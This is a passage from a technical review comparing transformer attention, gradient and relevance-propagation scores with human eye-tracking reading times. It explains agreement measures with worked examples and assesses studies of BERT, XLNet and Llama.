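| How they combine | Sum | – | Average |

The last column is the design of Mouratidi and Poesio, who use every token as a target but hide none of them.

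Wu and colleagues raise three objections to masking. First, the model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens, which may make the gradient uninformative. If so, the likely reason is that recovering "nurse" means ruling out "slowly" by grammar and "doctor" by meaning, and one number for each word mixes the two. Second, the model processes an incomplete sentence once for each token, while a reader sees the complete sentence once. Third, some readers in Hollenstein and Beinborn's data had a task that the model did not, such as rating the film.

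The second objection is weaker than it looks, since a word-by-word reader also works with an incomplete sentence most of the time. The third objection holds where readers had a task. But the correct-class design needs a class, and there is none in ordinary reading for understanding. For a novel such as the one in GECO, masking or another form of word prediction is the more natural choice.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

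Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output score itself among the words. A program starts with the score at the top of the model and splits it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the input tokens. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 6 and 2. The basic rule for a unit *i* that feeds units *j* is

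relevance(*i*) = the sum over *j* of [contribution of *i* to *j* ÷ total contributions to *j*] × relevance(*j*)

The total score stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the tokens' scores add up to the output score, except for small amounts assigned to constants in the model.

In some simpler networks, gradient times input has this property too. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that the property fails in transformers at the attention heads and at layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size. The rescaling cancels almost all the effect of making a vector larger, so gradient times input is nearly zero at this step and most of the relevance disappears.

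To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as fixed numbers while computing the gradient, then apply gradient times input as usual. This takes only a few code changes and doesn't change the model's predictions, but it ignores any effect a word has by changing where the model attends. Arras and colleagues describe a variant, AttnLRP, that includes this effect by splitting relevance equally between an attention weight and the vector it multiplies. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes attributing relevance to the positions of tokens.

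LRP is still less common than attention or gradient norms in studies of reading. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broader comparisons. It applies LRP, first-layer attention, last-layer attention, rollout and gradient times input to four multilingual models.

### From token scores to word scores

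Suppose a model gives the tokens "over" and "due" scores of .06 and .05, and gives "report", which stays whole, a score of .08. Researchers can combine the two pieces of "overdue" in three ways:

| | overdue | report | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | .11 | .08 | overdue |
| Mean | .055 | .08 | report |
| Maximum | .06 | .08 | report |

When a model splits a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues take the sum of the pieces' scores, Bensemann and colleagues the mean, and Mouratidi and Poesio the maximum. Summing makes sense for attention, because the pieces' scores are shares of a total, and Arras and colleagues note that L1 norms also allow it. But models tend to split long and rare words into more pieces, and readers also spend longer on these words, so summing can raise a model's agreement with readers just because of how words are split. Taking the mean removes this advantage, though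 it may understate the importance of a word whose meaning is mostly in one piece.

Models also put a lot of attention on tokens that no one reads. BERT adds a special token at each end of its input, and Clark and colleagues found that it attends heavily to the end token, although changing that attention has little effect on the output. Decoder models do something similar with their first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

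Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found an attention sink while measuring how attention falls with distance. In a small Llama model, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was about an eighth of the weight on one 5 positions back. At 100 positions back, the average was 3.7 times the weight at 5 positions, because their sampling had reached the start of the text.

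Dropping the special tokens is therefore standard practice. Brandl and colleagues (2022) go further and drop the first and last tokens of each sentence from the readers' data too, which removes some real words.

Most studies then divide each score by the sentence's total, to match the readers' shares. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change a rank correlation within one sentence. But it can by itself raise a correlation that pools words from many sentences, because shares are higher in short sentences for both the model and the readers.

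### The bias towards early tokens

In a decoder, later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so early tokens have more chances to receive attention. Consider three words and a decoder that attends equally to everything it can see:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 attends to | 1 | – | – |
| Word 2 attends to | .50 | .50 | – |
| Word 3 attends to | .33 | .33 | .33 |
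| Average received | .61 | .28 | .11 |

The first word scores more than five times as high as the third, even though each row spreads its attention equally over the words available to it. Averaging only over the words that can attend to each word narrows the gap, giving scores of .61, .42 and .33. Removing the gap entirely would also require multiplying each weight by the number of words available to its row.

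Rollout makes the bias worse with every layer. If the second of two tokens draws half its vector from the first in each layer, the first token's share is .5 after one layer, .75 after two and more than .999 after twelve. Adding residual connections at the usual weight of one half slows this drift towards the first token, but its share still reaches about .97 after twelve layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses how the drift interacts with the model's encoding of word positions, which can favour recent tokens.

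Real models do not behave like this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimated the strength of the residual connections separately for each layer instead of fixing it at one half. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this cut the average discrepancy between rollout and the actual influence of tokens at each position from .62 to .09. In these models, early and recent tokens typically had more influence than those in the middle. The fixed weight of one half, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for encoders, is therefore a poor default for decoders.

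Attention flow also favors earlier tokens, but less strongly. If all connections in a three-token decoder have equal capacity, the first token has three separate routes to the last token's position in the top layer, the second has two and the third has one. Metzger and colleagues rescale the flows by position so that every token gets the same value in such a uniform network.

Mouratidi and Poesio used this correction for Llama 3.1-8B, whose attention flow agreed with readers far less than BERT's did. They suspect the correction may have diluted the signal. The poor result could come from the method as much as from the model, so the test would be worth repeating with residual weights estimated for each layer.

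Gradients also favor early words when a study sums them over every target token, because the first word can affect all the later predictions and the last word almost none. Taking a single gradient of a class score avoids this, because every word comes before the classification. Hollenstein and Beinborn suggest comparing decoders with readers' first fixation durations instead, which exclude rereading.

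### The dispute over attention as explanation

Until 2019, many researchers presented attention weights as explanations without testing whether the weights explained the model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two tests on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes words in sequence.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The average rank correlations with gradients ranged from .08 to .47 across datasets. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, they ranged from .48 to .84. This fits the later finding that attention in the upper layers of transformers is less informative about individual words, because their vectors have already mixed.

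Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and an alternative set emphasised "was", yet the network's output stayed the same. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either one would be misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that the network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, while Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights for each text separately without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also held that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

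Their own tests had mixed results. On two news-classification tasks, forcing the attention to be uniform barely lowered performance, so those tasks couldn't be used to judge whether attention weights reflect word importance. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, they gave the learned weights to a simple model that saw each word in isolation. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was .75 with those weights, .40 with uniform ones and .50 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently carried information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the weights from the differently trained network did as well as the originals.

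Bastings and Filippova questioned the use of attention for this purpose. They argued that gradients, LRP and deletion directly show a developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. These methods cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one step within it. They acknowledged that some saliency methods are unreliable too, and they considered the role of attention worth studying for its own sake.

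Later work on transformers has mostly supported Jain and Wallace's criticism of raw averages, but has found more use for attention than their paper's title suggests. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, agree that averaging over heads is unreliable, and instead used deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each head. The resulting scores matched those of methods that delete words many times, but took much less computation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) likewise looks for ways to build attention into established explanation methods, and describes using attention directly as still debated.

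Dangal and Shakya directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small decoders, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24% at short range. Predictions did not improve overall in any of the four, and one Llama model showed signs of getting worse. They conclude that average attention is largely descriptive, and that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors. The evidence is limited because they ran each of the two Llama models with only two random seeds and did not confirm the increase at longer range.

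Claims about rollout have also become more modest. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout scores as a description of what attention passes between tokens, rather than of exactly how the tokens' vectors change.

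## Measuring agreement between readers and a model

Once every word has one score from readers and one from a model, researchers use a single number to measure how well the two lists of scores agree. They can choose from several measures, and the same two lists can look alike by one and quite different by another.

Take the averaged reader shares for "She won the medal in 1892" and suppose that a model gives the same words these scores:

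| | She | won | the | medal | in | 1892 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' share | .125 | .20 | .025 | .35 | 0 | .30 |
| Model's score | .10 | .30 | .05 | .35 | .08 | .12 |
| Readers' rank | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Model's rank | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The readers and the model both rank "medal" highest. They differ most on "1892", which gets 30% of the readers' fixation time but 12% of the model's total word importance.

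### Correlation

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. When no words are tied, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of words. Four words in the example are one rank off, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 210 = .886. The measure ignores amounts. Swapping "the" and "in", which readers barely looked at, costs as much as swapping "won" and "1892".

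Kendall's τ also uses ranks, but it counts pairs of words. The readers and the model put 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order and 2 in opposite orders, so τ is (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = .73. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same data, so a Kendall value from one study is not comparable with a Spearman value from another.

The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line. In the example it is also .73, mainly because the model's score for "1892" is far below the readers'. A single word with a very high score can dominate the correlation. Cosine similarity resembles Pearson but doesn't subtract the averages first, which makes high values easy to reach. It is .90 for the example, but even a model that gave all six words the same score would get .79.

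Whether a change to a model appears to help can depend on the choice of correlation measure. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a language model to predict how long programmers look at each word of a program. On one set of Java code, rewarding the model for Pearson correlation during training raised its Pearson score from .33 to .45, but its Spearman score only from .46 to .47.

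### Kullback–Leibler divergence

If both lists add up to 1, researchers can treat them as probability distributions and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the readers. This is the sum over all words of

readers' share × ln(readers' share ÷ model's share)

| She | won | the | medal | in | 1892 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .028 | −.081 | −.017 | 0 | 0 | .275 | .204 |

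The total is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Identical lists have a divergence of 0, and there is no upper limit. Here "1892" alone contributes more than the total. The divergence rises sharply when a model gives very little weight to a word that readers spent time on. A word that nobody looked at drops out of the sum, so the .08 that the model gives to "in" adds nothing directly.

The divergence also depends on its direction. The divergence of the readers from the model is infinite, because the model gives weight to a word with a reader share of 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each list with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions and can't exceed .693 nats. For the example it is .056.

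Divergence also depends on how sharply a model concentrates its scores. If we square the model's scores and rescale them to add up to 1, the Spearman correlation stays at .886, but the divergence doubles to .41, slightly worse than the .39 for a model that scores every word equally. A poor divergence may therefore result more from how a study computed or rescaled the scores than from which words the model favours.

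A divergence is hard to interpret without a reference point such as the equal-scores model. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of network with people who read film plots to answer questions. The attention of the LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, diverged less from the readers' attention than that of XLNet, a transformer. The difference of .003 was statistically significant, but the measure itself doesn't show whether it is large.

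### Yes-or-no labels

Some models supply labels instead of scores. For instance, a chatbot asked to list the important words might list only "won" and "medal". The usual measure of agreement is then ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen labelled word has a higher reader share than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half.

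Two labelled and four unlabelled words make eight pairs. "Medal" ranks above all four unlabelled words, and "won" ranks above every one except "1892", so the AUC is 7/8, or .875. Random labels would average .5. The measure doesn't penalise a model for labelling too few words, so one that labelled only "medal" would get a perfect score of 1.

An AUC can also seem better than it is when few words have the label. In their webcam study, Brandl and colleagues tested how well reading times picked out the answer to a question within a paragraph. For English, the AUC averaged about .60. The paragraphs averaged 97 tokens and the answers 2.6, so at an AUC of .60, about 38 other tokens would typically outrank a token from the answer. The study also uses "AUC" for the area under a different curve, where .5 means that people and model are aligned, so those figures should be read separately.

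A simpler approach is to compare the average reading measure of labelled and unlabelled words. In the example, labelled words have a mean share of .275 and unlabelled words .113. If we leave out "in" because nobody looked at it, the mean for unlabelled words rises to .15.

The treatment of skipped words makes a large difference in real data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating LLM, EEG, and Eye-Tracking Biomarker Analysis for Word-Level Neural State Classification*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sort words from ZuCo's relation task by their relevance to the relation. They report two comparisons of fixations per word, one with skipped words and one without:

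| | High relevance | Low relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped words count as 0 | 1.06 | .66 | 1.61 |
| Fixated words only | 1.51 | 1.40 | 1.08 |

The abstract reverses these descriptions, but an average can be below 1 only if it includes skipped words. Dividing the upper row by the lower one implies that people fixated about 70% of the high-relevance words and 47% of the others. Most of the difference therefore comes from whether people looked at a word at all, which depends heavily on its length.

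A difference in means also does not show how much two groups overlap. With enough words, a small difference becomes statistically significant even if the groups are almost indistinguishable. Reporting an AUC alongside the difference would show the overlap.

### Variance explained on unseen text

A regression model can combine many quantities from inside a language model, such as the weights of every attention head, into one prediction of what readers do. Researchers fit it on some texts and test it on others, because with many predictors it can fit the noise in the data it has seen. The score is

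*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the average)

*R*² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for predicting the average every time, and negative for anything worse. If we used the example model's scores directly as predictions of the reader shares, *R*² would be 1 − .050 ÷ .102 = .51.

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* used this method to predict how often each reader went back from one word to a given earlier word. The researchers used each attention head's weight between the two words as a separate predictor. They fitted the regression model on four articles, tested it on a fifth, and repeated this until every article had been the test article.

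A high *R*² of this kind shows that the attention heads contain information about readers' behaviour that the regression model can extract once it is fitted to eye-tracking data. It doesn't show that the language model's average attention ranks words as readers do, because the regression model may have given most heads little or no weight and some a negative weight.

### Within sentences or across them

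For all these measures, researchers must decide which words to compare with one another. Most studies of isolated sentences compute a correlation within each sentence and then average the correlations. Others pool the words of all sentences and compute one correlation.

Pooling can create agreement out of nothing. Suppose a model gets the order exactly backwards in a two-word sentence and again in a five-word one:

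| | Two-word sentence | Five-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | .60, .40 | .30, .25, .20, .15, .10 |
| Model | .40, .60 | .10, .15, .20, .25, .30 |

The Spearman correlation is −1 within each sentence but +.25 over all seven words, because words in the shorter sentence have higher shares in both lists. Multiplying each share by the number of words in its sentence removes this effect and changes the correlation over all seven words to −1.

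Pooling words across sentences can also lower a correlation. A word's share depends on its neighbours, because a long word stands out among short words but not among other long ones. Even after correcting for sentence length, Hollenstein and Beinborn found that the correlation between readers' shares and word length on ZuCo fell from .75 within sentences to .47 over all words.

In their 2022 study of ZuCo, Brandl and colleagues report both units for Pearson and Spearman and find that the ranking of models hardly changes. There are exceptions, however. In the relation task, a small self-attention network that they trained from scratch ties with BERT's attention flow by one calculation and falls far behind by another:

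| | Small network | BERT attention flow |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, within sentences | .61 | .61 |
| Spearman, pooled | .49 | .56 |
| Pearson, within sentences | .44 | .60 |
| Pearson, pooled | .27 | .51 |

Agreement can also be measured over units longer than a sentence. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which covers people reading language models' answers, calculates correlations across the words in each response. Sood and colleagues compare whole documents, reasoning that a person answering a question draws on the entire text. The score then depends on whether the model gives more weight to the right sentences, as well as to the right words within them.

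### The spread between sentences

Correlations within short sentences are very noisy. In a three-word sentence without ties, the Spearman correlation can only be −1, −.5, .5 or 1. If a model's scores were unrelated to the readers', the correlations for sentences of *n* words would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 1), which is .45 for six words and .23 for twenty.

Hollenstein and Beinborn found that agreement varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about .22 on ZuCo, where sentences averaged 19.5 words, and .39 on GECO, where they averaged 12.7. The formula gives about .23 and .29 for unrelated scores at those lengths. Real agreement reduces the spread, so average length is unlikely to explain all of the .39. GECO's shortest sentences probably add to it, and the model may also match readers better on some kinds of sentence than on others.

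Because of this spread, Hollenstein and Beinborn advise disregarding small differences between their models. But the standard deviation measures how much individual sentences vary, and an average over many sentences is far more precise. With 4,926 sentences from GECO, the standard error of the average is .39 ÷ √4,926, or about .006. BERT's lead of .03 over a smaller variant is several times that. The lead may be too small to matter, but variation between sentences is not a good reason to dismiss it.

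### Permutation baselines

Researchers estimate chance agreement by shuffling the model's scores among the words of each sentence and computing the agreement again. Hollenstein and Beinborn did this 100 times and got an average correlation of 0 in every condition. Shuffling always brings the average of an ordinary correlation to 0, apart from sampling error, so this result is mostly a check on the code.

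The distribution of the shuffled results is more useful. Six scores can go in 720 orders, and 12 of those would agree with the example's readers at .886 or better. A single shuffled sentence would score this well by chance one time in 60, as would six or seven sentences in a corpus of 400 like it. A high average across the corpus is very unlikely to occur by chance, so almost any score with some relation to reading, including word length, will beat the shuffle.

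### The ceiling set by readers

A model can't be expected to match readers perfectly when readers don't match one another. Su and McMillan estimated a human reference by holding out each programmer in turn and comparing that person with the others. In one of their studies these Pearson correlations ranged from .08 to .57, depending on the person and the piece of code. The trained model often exceeded the human reference, but not by every measure:

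| Task (human reference / model) | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code within a project | .38 / .45 | .38 / .47 | .27 / .33 | .64 / .66 |
| Finding bugs in C code | .21 / .25 | .29 / .34 | .20 / .23 | .42 / .38 |
| Describing single Java functions | .53 / .48 | .46 / .49 | .32 / .34 | .73 / .72 |

For single functions, the model ranks the words better than a held-out person does, but it does worse on the two measures that use amounts. Su and McMillan write that cosine similarity is always highest among humans, but their own figures for the first task show the opposite.

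As Su and McMillan point out, a model that exceeds the human reference isn't more human than the readers. One person's reading times contain a lot of noise, and a model's prediction doesn't have to. Suppose each reader's scores consist of a shared pattern plus independent noise, and any two readers correlate at .36. A model that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would correlate with each reader at √.36, or .60.

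The gap is wider for averaged scores. With twelve such readers, one person would correlate with the average of the other eleven at about .56, while the perfect model would reach .93 against the average of all twelve. A held-out reader's agreement is therefore a useful reference point, but the expected maximum for a model is the square root of the averaged scores' reliability. If ZuCo's twelve readers had a reliability of only .54, as the rough estimate from MECO suggests, no model could be expected to score much above .73. The correlation of .63 that Brandl and colleagues found in 2022 for BERT's attention flow on the film reviews would then be closer to the maximum than it looks.

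### New readers and new sentences

A significance test supports conclusions only about the population it samples. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* gave each language model one score per reader, then compared the models with paired *t*-tests across 51 readers. Two of the three main vision-language models predicted regressions significantly better than their text-only counterparts (*p* = .007 and .002). Because the tests sampled readers, they support conclusions about how these particular models would compare on other readers, not about vision-language models in general.

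These tests indicate that the advantage would probably reappear if other people read the same five articles, but not that it would hold for other articles. If one article happened to suit the vision-language models, it would raise their scores for all 51 readers, and recruiting more readers would make the *p*-value smaller without removing that effect. Testing on an article that the regression model hasn't seen guards against overfitting, but there are still only five articles. Even if a model won on all five, a two-sided sign test across articles would give *p* = .06.

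Studies that test across thousands of sentences with only a dozen readers have the reverse problem. To generalise to new readers and new texts, an analysis has to treat both as samples, for example with a mixed-effects regression model, and it needs a reasonable number of each.

### Five measures on the same data

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, applied five measures to a sentiment classifier and two sets of eye-tracking data. One was ZuCo's film reviews. The other was ETSA-II, in which seven people labelled 392 sentences from film reviews and Twitter posts as positive or negative. Besides Spearman correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, they used three measures of their own:

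- Word overlap is the proportion of the model's top few words that are also among the readers' top few.
- The part-of-speech rate divides the proportion of, say, adjectives among the top words by their proportion in the whole sentence.
- The sentiment-word rate takes as many top words as the sentence has sentiment words, and gives the proportion of them that are sentiment words.

The measures disagree about which data the model matches better:

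| Measure | ZuCo | ETSA-II | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Higher | Lower | ZuCo |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Larger | Smaller for three of four reading measures | ETSA-II |
| Overlap of top four words | About 50% | About 40% | ZuCo |
| Adjective rate in top four (model / readers) | 1.66 / 1.94 | 2.51 / 1.66 | ZuCo |
| Sentiment-word rate | Model about equal to readers | Model above readers | ZuCo |

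Zhao and colleagues interpret the first two rows as showing that the model matches readers better in ranking on ZuCo and better in amounts on ETSA-II. The ETSA-II result is weak evidence of a better match, because the model's divergence from random scores also fell, from .15 on ZuCo to .07 on ETSA-II. Its attention was probably just flatter on ETSA-II, which would bring it closer to almost any list of scores.

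Their Spearman figures also need careful reading, because they took absolute values before averaging over sentences. A reversed ranking therefore counts as agreement, and random importance scores reach .22 on ZuCo and .20 on ETSA-II instead of 0. The part-of-speech and sentiment-word rates don't measure agreement directly, since a model and a reader can both favour adjectives while choosing different ones.

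The choice of measure also affects whether training on eye movements appears to work. When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier to predict reading measures as a second task, its Spearman correlation with the ETSA-II readers rose, but the divergence barely changed.

The classifier has a limitation that none of the five measures shows. For these comparisons, Zhao and colleagues used a version with no layer that mixes information between words, so its attention score for a word, before rescaling within the sentence, is the same wherever the word appears. Any agreement with readers therefore came from the words without their context.

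## What comparisons of attention and gradients with reading times have found

Studies published between 2020 and 2022 seem to disagree about whether transformers give weight to the same words as readers. Two found little resemblance between attention weights and gaze, while three reported strong correlations. Most of the disagreement disappears if we group the results by the layer the weights came from. Later results for decoder models such as Llama are harder to explain.

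### Attention and gaze on film plots

Sood and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 23 native English speakers, who between them read 32 film plot summaries of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. The team compared the readers with three kinds of network trained on the same task: LSTMs, XLNet, and convolutional networks (CNNs), which process a text in short windows of neighbouring words. They chose 16 plots on which most of the LSTMs and CNNs, the two older designs, had answered wrongly, and 16 on which most had answered correctly.

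Sood and colleagues found that XLNet's last-layer attention diverged more from gaze than the LSTMs' did. They also tested whether a network answers better when its attention is closer to gaze. For each network, they counted how many of nine versions answered correctly on each plot and correlated this count with the divergence between attention and gaze.

| | Accuracy on validation questions | Correlation of correct answers with divergence |
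|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −.16 (not significant) |

The negative correlations mean the LSTMs' and CNNs' attention was closer to the readers' on plots where more versions answered correctly. XLNet didn't show this pattern, but it was the most accurate of the three, and Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention doesn't guarantee the best performance.

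The evidence for a difference between the networks is weaker than it appears in the table. The XLNet versions answered nearly all the questions on these plots correctly, so there was hardly any variation in accuracy for the divergence to correlate with. Eighteen people read the hard plots and five others read the easy ones, so differences between the two groups of people or the two sets of texts may have contributed to the strong correlations for the LSTMs and CNNs.

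Later papers often misdescribe this result. *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) and Mouratidi and Poesio both cite it as a non-significant correlation between XLNet's attention and gaze. But the −.16 relates divergence to correct answers, and Sood and colleagues did not report a word-by-word correlation between attention and gaze. Their study therefore conflicts less with the later ones than those citations suggest.

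### Gradients and the last layer

Hollenstein and Beinborn computed word-by word correlations, using 924 sentences from the film reviews and natural Wikipedia reading in the two versions of ZuCo, and 4,926 sentences from GECO. They tested BERT and two lighter variants. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT's output, and ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer.

| | Saliency, ZuCo | Saliency, GECO | Last-layer attention, ZuCo | Last-layer attention, GECO |
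|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .68 | .54 | .11 | .18 |
| DistilBERT | .64 | .51 | .03 | .06 |
| ALBERT | .62 | .48 | .37 | .26 |

They concluded that human reading patterns correlate strongly with saliency and not with attention. However, their gradients cover the whole model, while their attention weights come from the last layer alone, where the tokens' information has already mixed. The low correlations for attention could therefore be due to the choice of layer.

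ALBERT's results fit this explanation. On ZuCo, its last-layer attention matches human fixations about three times as well as BERT's, although its saliency matches them slightly less well. ALBERT's last layer has the same parameters as its first, so it may weight words much as a first layer does. Hollenstein and Beinborn did not test this.

All three models' saliency matched human fixations less closely on GECO than on ZuCo, possibly because GECO's readers were following a novel, while the models were given each sentence separately. When a name such as "Sherlock Holmes" comes up again, readers process it more easily, but the models treat it as new.

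Bensemann and colleagues tested the effect of the layer on a much larger scale. They correlated total reading time with the attention in every layer of 31 versions of 11 transformers, including XLNet, without any fine-tuning. Their six eye-tracking datasets included ZuCo, GECO, Provo and the film-plot recordings of Sood and colleagues. The first layer generally gave the strongest correlations, which Bensemann and colleagues describe as moderate to strong.

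Morger, Brandl, Beinborn and Hollenstein (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, extended the comparison to four languages, using monolingual and multilingual models. This time gradient saliency, first-layer attention and attention flow all correlated strongly with eye-tracking data in every language. Because the study included the same kind of saliency comparison, its results show that the earlier conclusion about attention applies only to the last layer.

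A high correlation at the first layer also shows only that the model and the readers favour similar words, not that they arrive at a similar understanding of the sentence. Each token enters this layer as a vector that represents just the token and its position. The attention that "report" receives there can therefore depend on which other words are in the sentence, but not on a representation of their combined meaning.

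### The E-Z Reader as a point of comparison

A correlation of .6 or .7 is hard to judge without knowing how well a model designed to simulate reading would do. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues included such a model for comparison, the E-Z Reader, which Reichle, Rayner and others developed in the 1990s to simulate eye movements.

E-Z Reader simulates a reader who attends to one word at a time and recognises it in two stages. After the first stage, the reader starts to prepare a saccade to the next word. After the second, the reader's attention moves to that word, usually before the eyes have left the current one. Rare and unpredictable words take longer to process, so the eyes stay on them longer. If the next word is easy enough, the reader completes the first stage of recognising it while the saccade to it is still in preparation. The reader then cancels that saccade and prepares one to the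 word after, skipping the easy word.

Brandl and colleagues compared the E-Z Reader with three pre-trained transformers: BERT, RoBERTa (which has BERT's design but was trained longer on more text) and T5 (which combines an encoder with a decoder). They also ranked words by their rarity in the British National Corpus. For the transformers, they calculated both attention flow and average last-layer attention.

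On ZuCo's film reviews, the E-Z Reader and word rarity agreed best with the readers, followed by the transformers' attention flow. In the relation search, BERT's flow came first and the E-Z Reader followed. Brandl and colleagues also published separate results for 48 Wikipedia sentences that people read both naturally and while searching. For natural reading, the correlations were:

| | Attention flow | Last-layer attention |
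|---|---|---|
| BERT | .69 | .12 |
| RoBERTa | .52 | .09 |
| T5 | .48 | .16 |

On the same sentences, the E-Z Reader reached .57 and word rarity .58. BERT was clearly ahead of both, but RoBERTa and T5 were behind, so the claim that transformers in general rival cognitive models of reading is exaggerated. The E-Z Reader was also a lower standard than one might expect, because word rarity alone did just as well.

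The last-layer correlation of .12 for BERT is close to Hollenstein and Beinborn's .11, although the two studies used different sentences. Averaging over heads was not the only cause of the low correlations. Brandl and colleagues also picked the last-layer head that best matched the readers for each sentence. Using the eye-tracking data to choose the head favored higher correlations, but they were still generally weaker than those for flow.

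BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, so the gap of .17 between them must come from their training or from how they split words into tokens. Brandl and colleagues mention training data, BERT's extra task of judging whether two sentences are consecutive, and lucky training settings as possible causes, but don't settle on one. Bensemann and colleagues found that a model's size was unrelated to its agreement with readers and suggested that something about its architecture was responsible, but architecture can't explain the gap between BERT and RoBERTa.

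### BERT against Llama

All the models discussed so far are encoders or contain one. Bensemann and colleagues excluded decoders such as GPT-2 because their method required that every token can attend to every other. Mouratidi and Poesio tested whether the results also hold for a recent decoder, Llama 3.1-8B, comparing it with BERT.

They took the two Wikipedia tasks from ZuCo 1.0 and gave both models the sentences with instructions like those the readers had received. They did not fine-tune either model. Each correlation in the table is an average over five eye-tracking measures and a composite of the five:

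| | BERT, natural | Llama, natural | BERT, relation search | Llama, relation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | .69 | .40 | .56 | Similar to natural |
| Attention flow | .74 | −.11 | .62 | .05 |
| Gradient saliency | .68 | .27 | .53 | .18 |

BERT's best layer was its first, as in the earlier studies. Llama's was its second, because its first had a correlation around zero. In both models, agreement generally fell after the best layer but rose somewhat towards the end. Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that the early layers correspond to quick processing of a word's surface features, and the final ones to expectations that readers form from context. Their explanation of the final layers is speculative, since they did not test what those layers respond to.

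Mouratidi and Poesio did not mask any tokens and used neither the film reviews nor the readers of ZuCo 2.0, but their .68 for BERT's saliency is the same as Hollenstein and Beinborn's figure for ZuCo. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests BERT's agreement with readers doesn't depend on the details of how one computes a gradient. Wu and colleagues' .61 for film reviews is in the same range.

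The choice of eye-tracking measure made little difference either. For natural reading, BERT's correlations had a standard deviation of only .007 to .02 across the six measures, even though one of them, average pupil size, is not a reading time. If skipped words count as zero, a word's average pupil score mostly reflects how many people looked at it. The other measures, such as first fixation duration and fixation count, also depend heavily on skipping, which is probably why a single composite could capture 94% of their variance. Much of BERT's agreement with the readers may therefore be agreement about which words they skipped.

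Hollenstein and Beinborn suggested comparing decoders with first fixation durations, but doing so did not close Llama's gap with BERT. Llama's second-layer correlations averaged .40 across the six measures, with a standard deviation of .009, so none of them can have been more than about .02 above that average.

### Why Llama agrees less

Mouratidi and Poesio's main explanation is that the models were trained differently. They consider BERT's gap-filling closer to reading for comprehension than Llama's next-word prediction. As evidence, they report that Llama's scores correlated more strongly with surprisal than with word length, frequency or function, whereas BERT's attention was only slightly related to surprisal.

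This evidence shows that the two models weight words differently, but not that the training objective is the reason. BERT and Llama also differ in whether a token can attend to later words, how they split words, and what text they were trained on. To isolate the effect of the objective, a comparison would need at least an encoder and a decoder with the same training data and tokenizer. Even then, the direction of attention would usually change along with the objective.

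Mouratidi and Poesio acknowledge that the models also differ in size. The version of BERT they used has 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), while Llama has 8 billion. They suggest that a larger model may spread the relevant information over more layers and parameters, which would weaken the correlation for any one layer.

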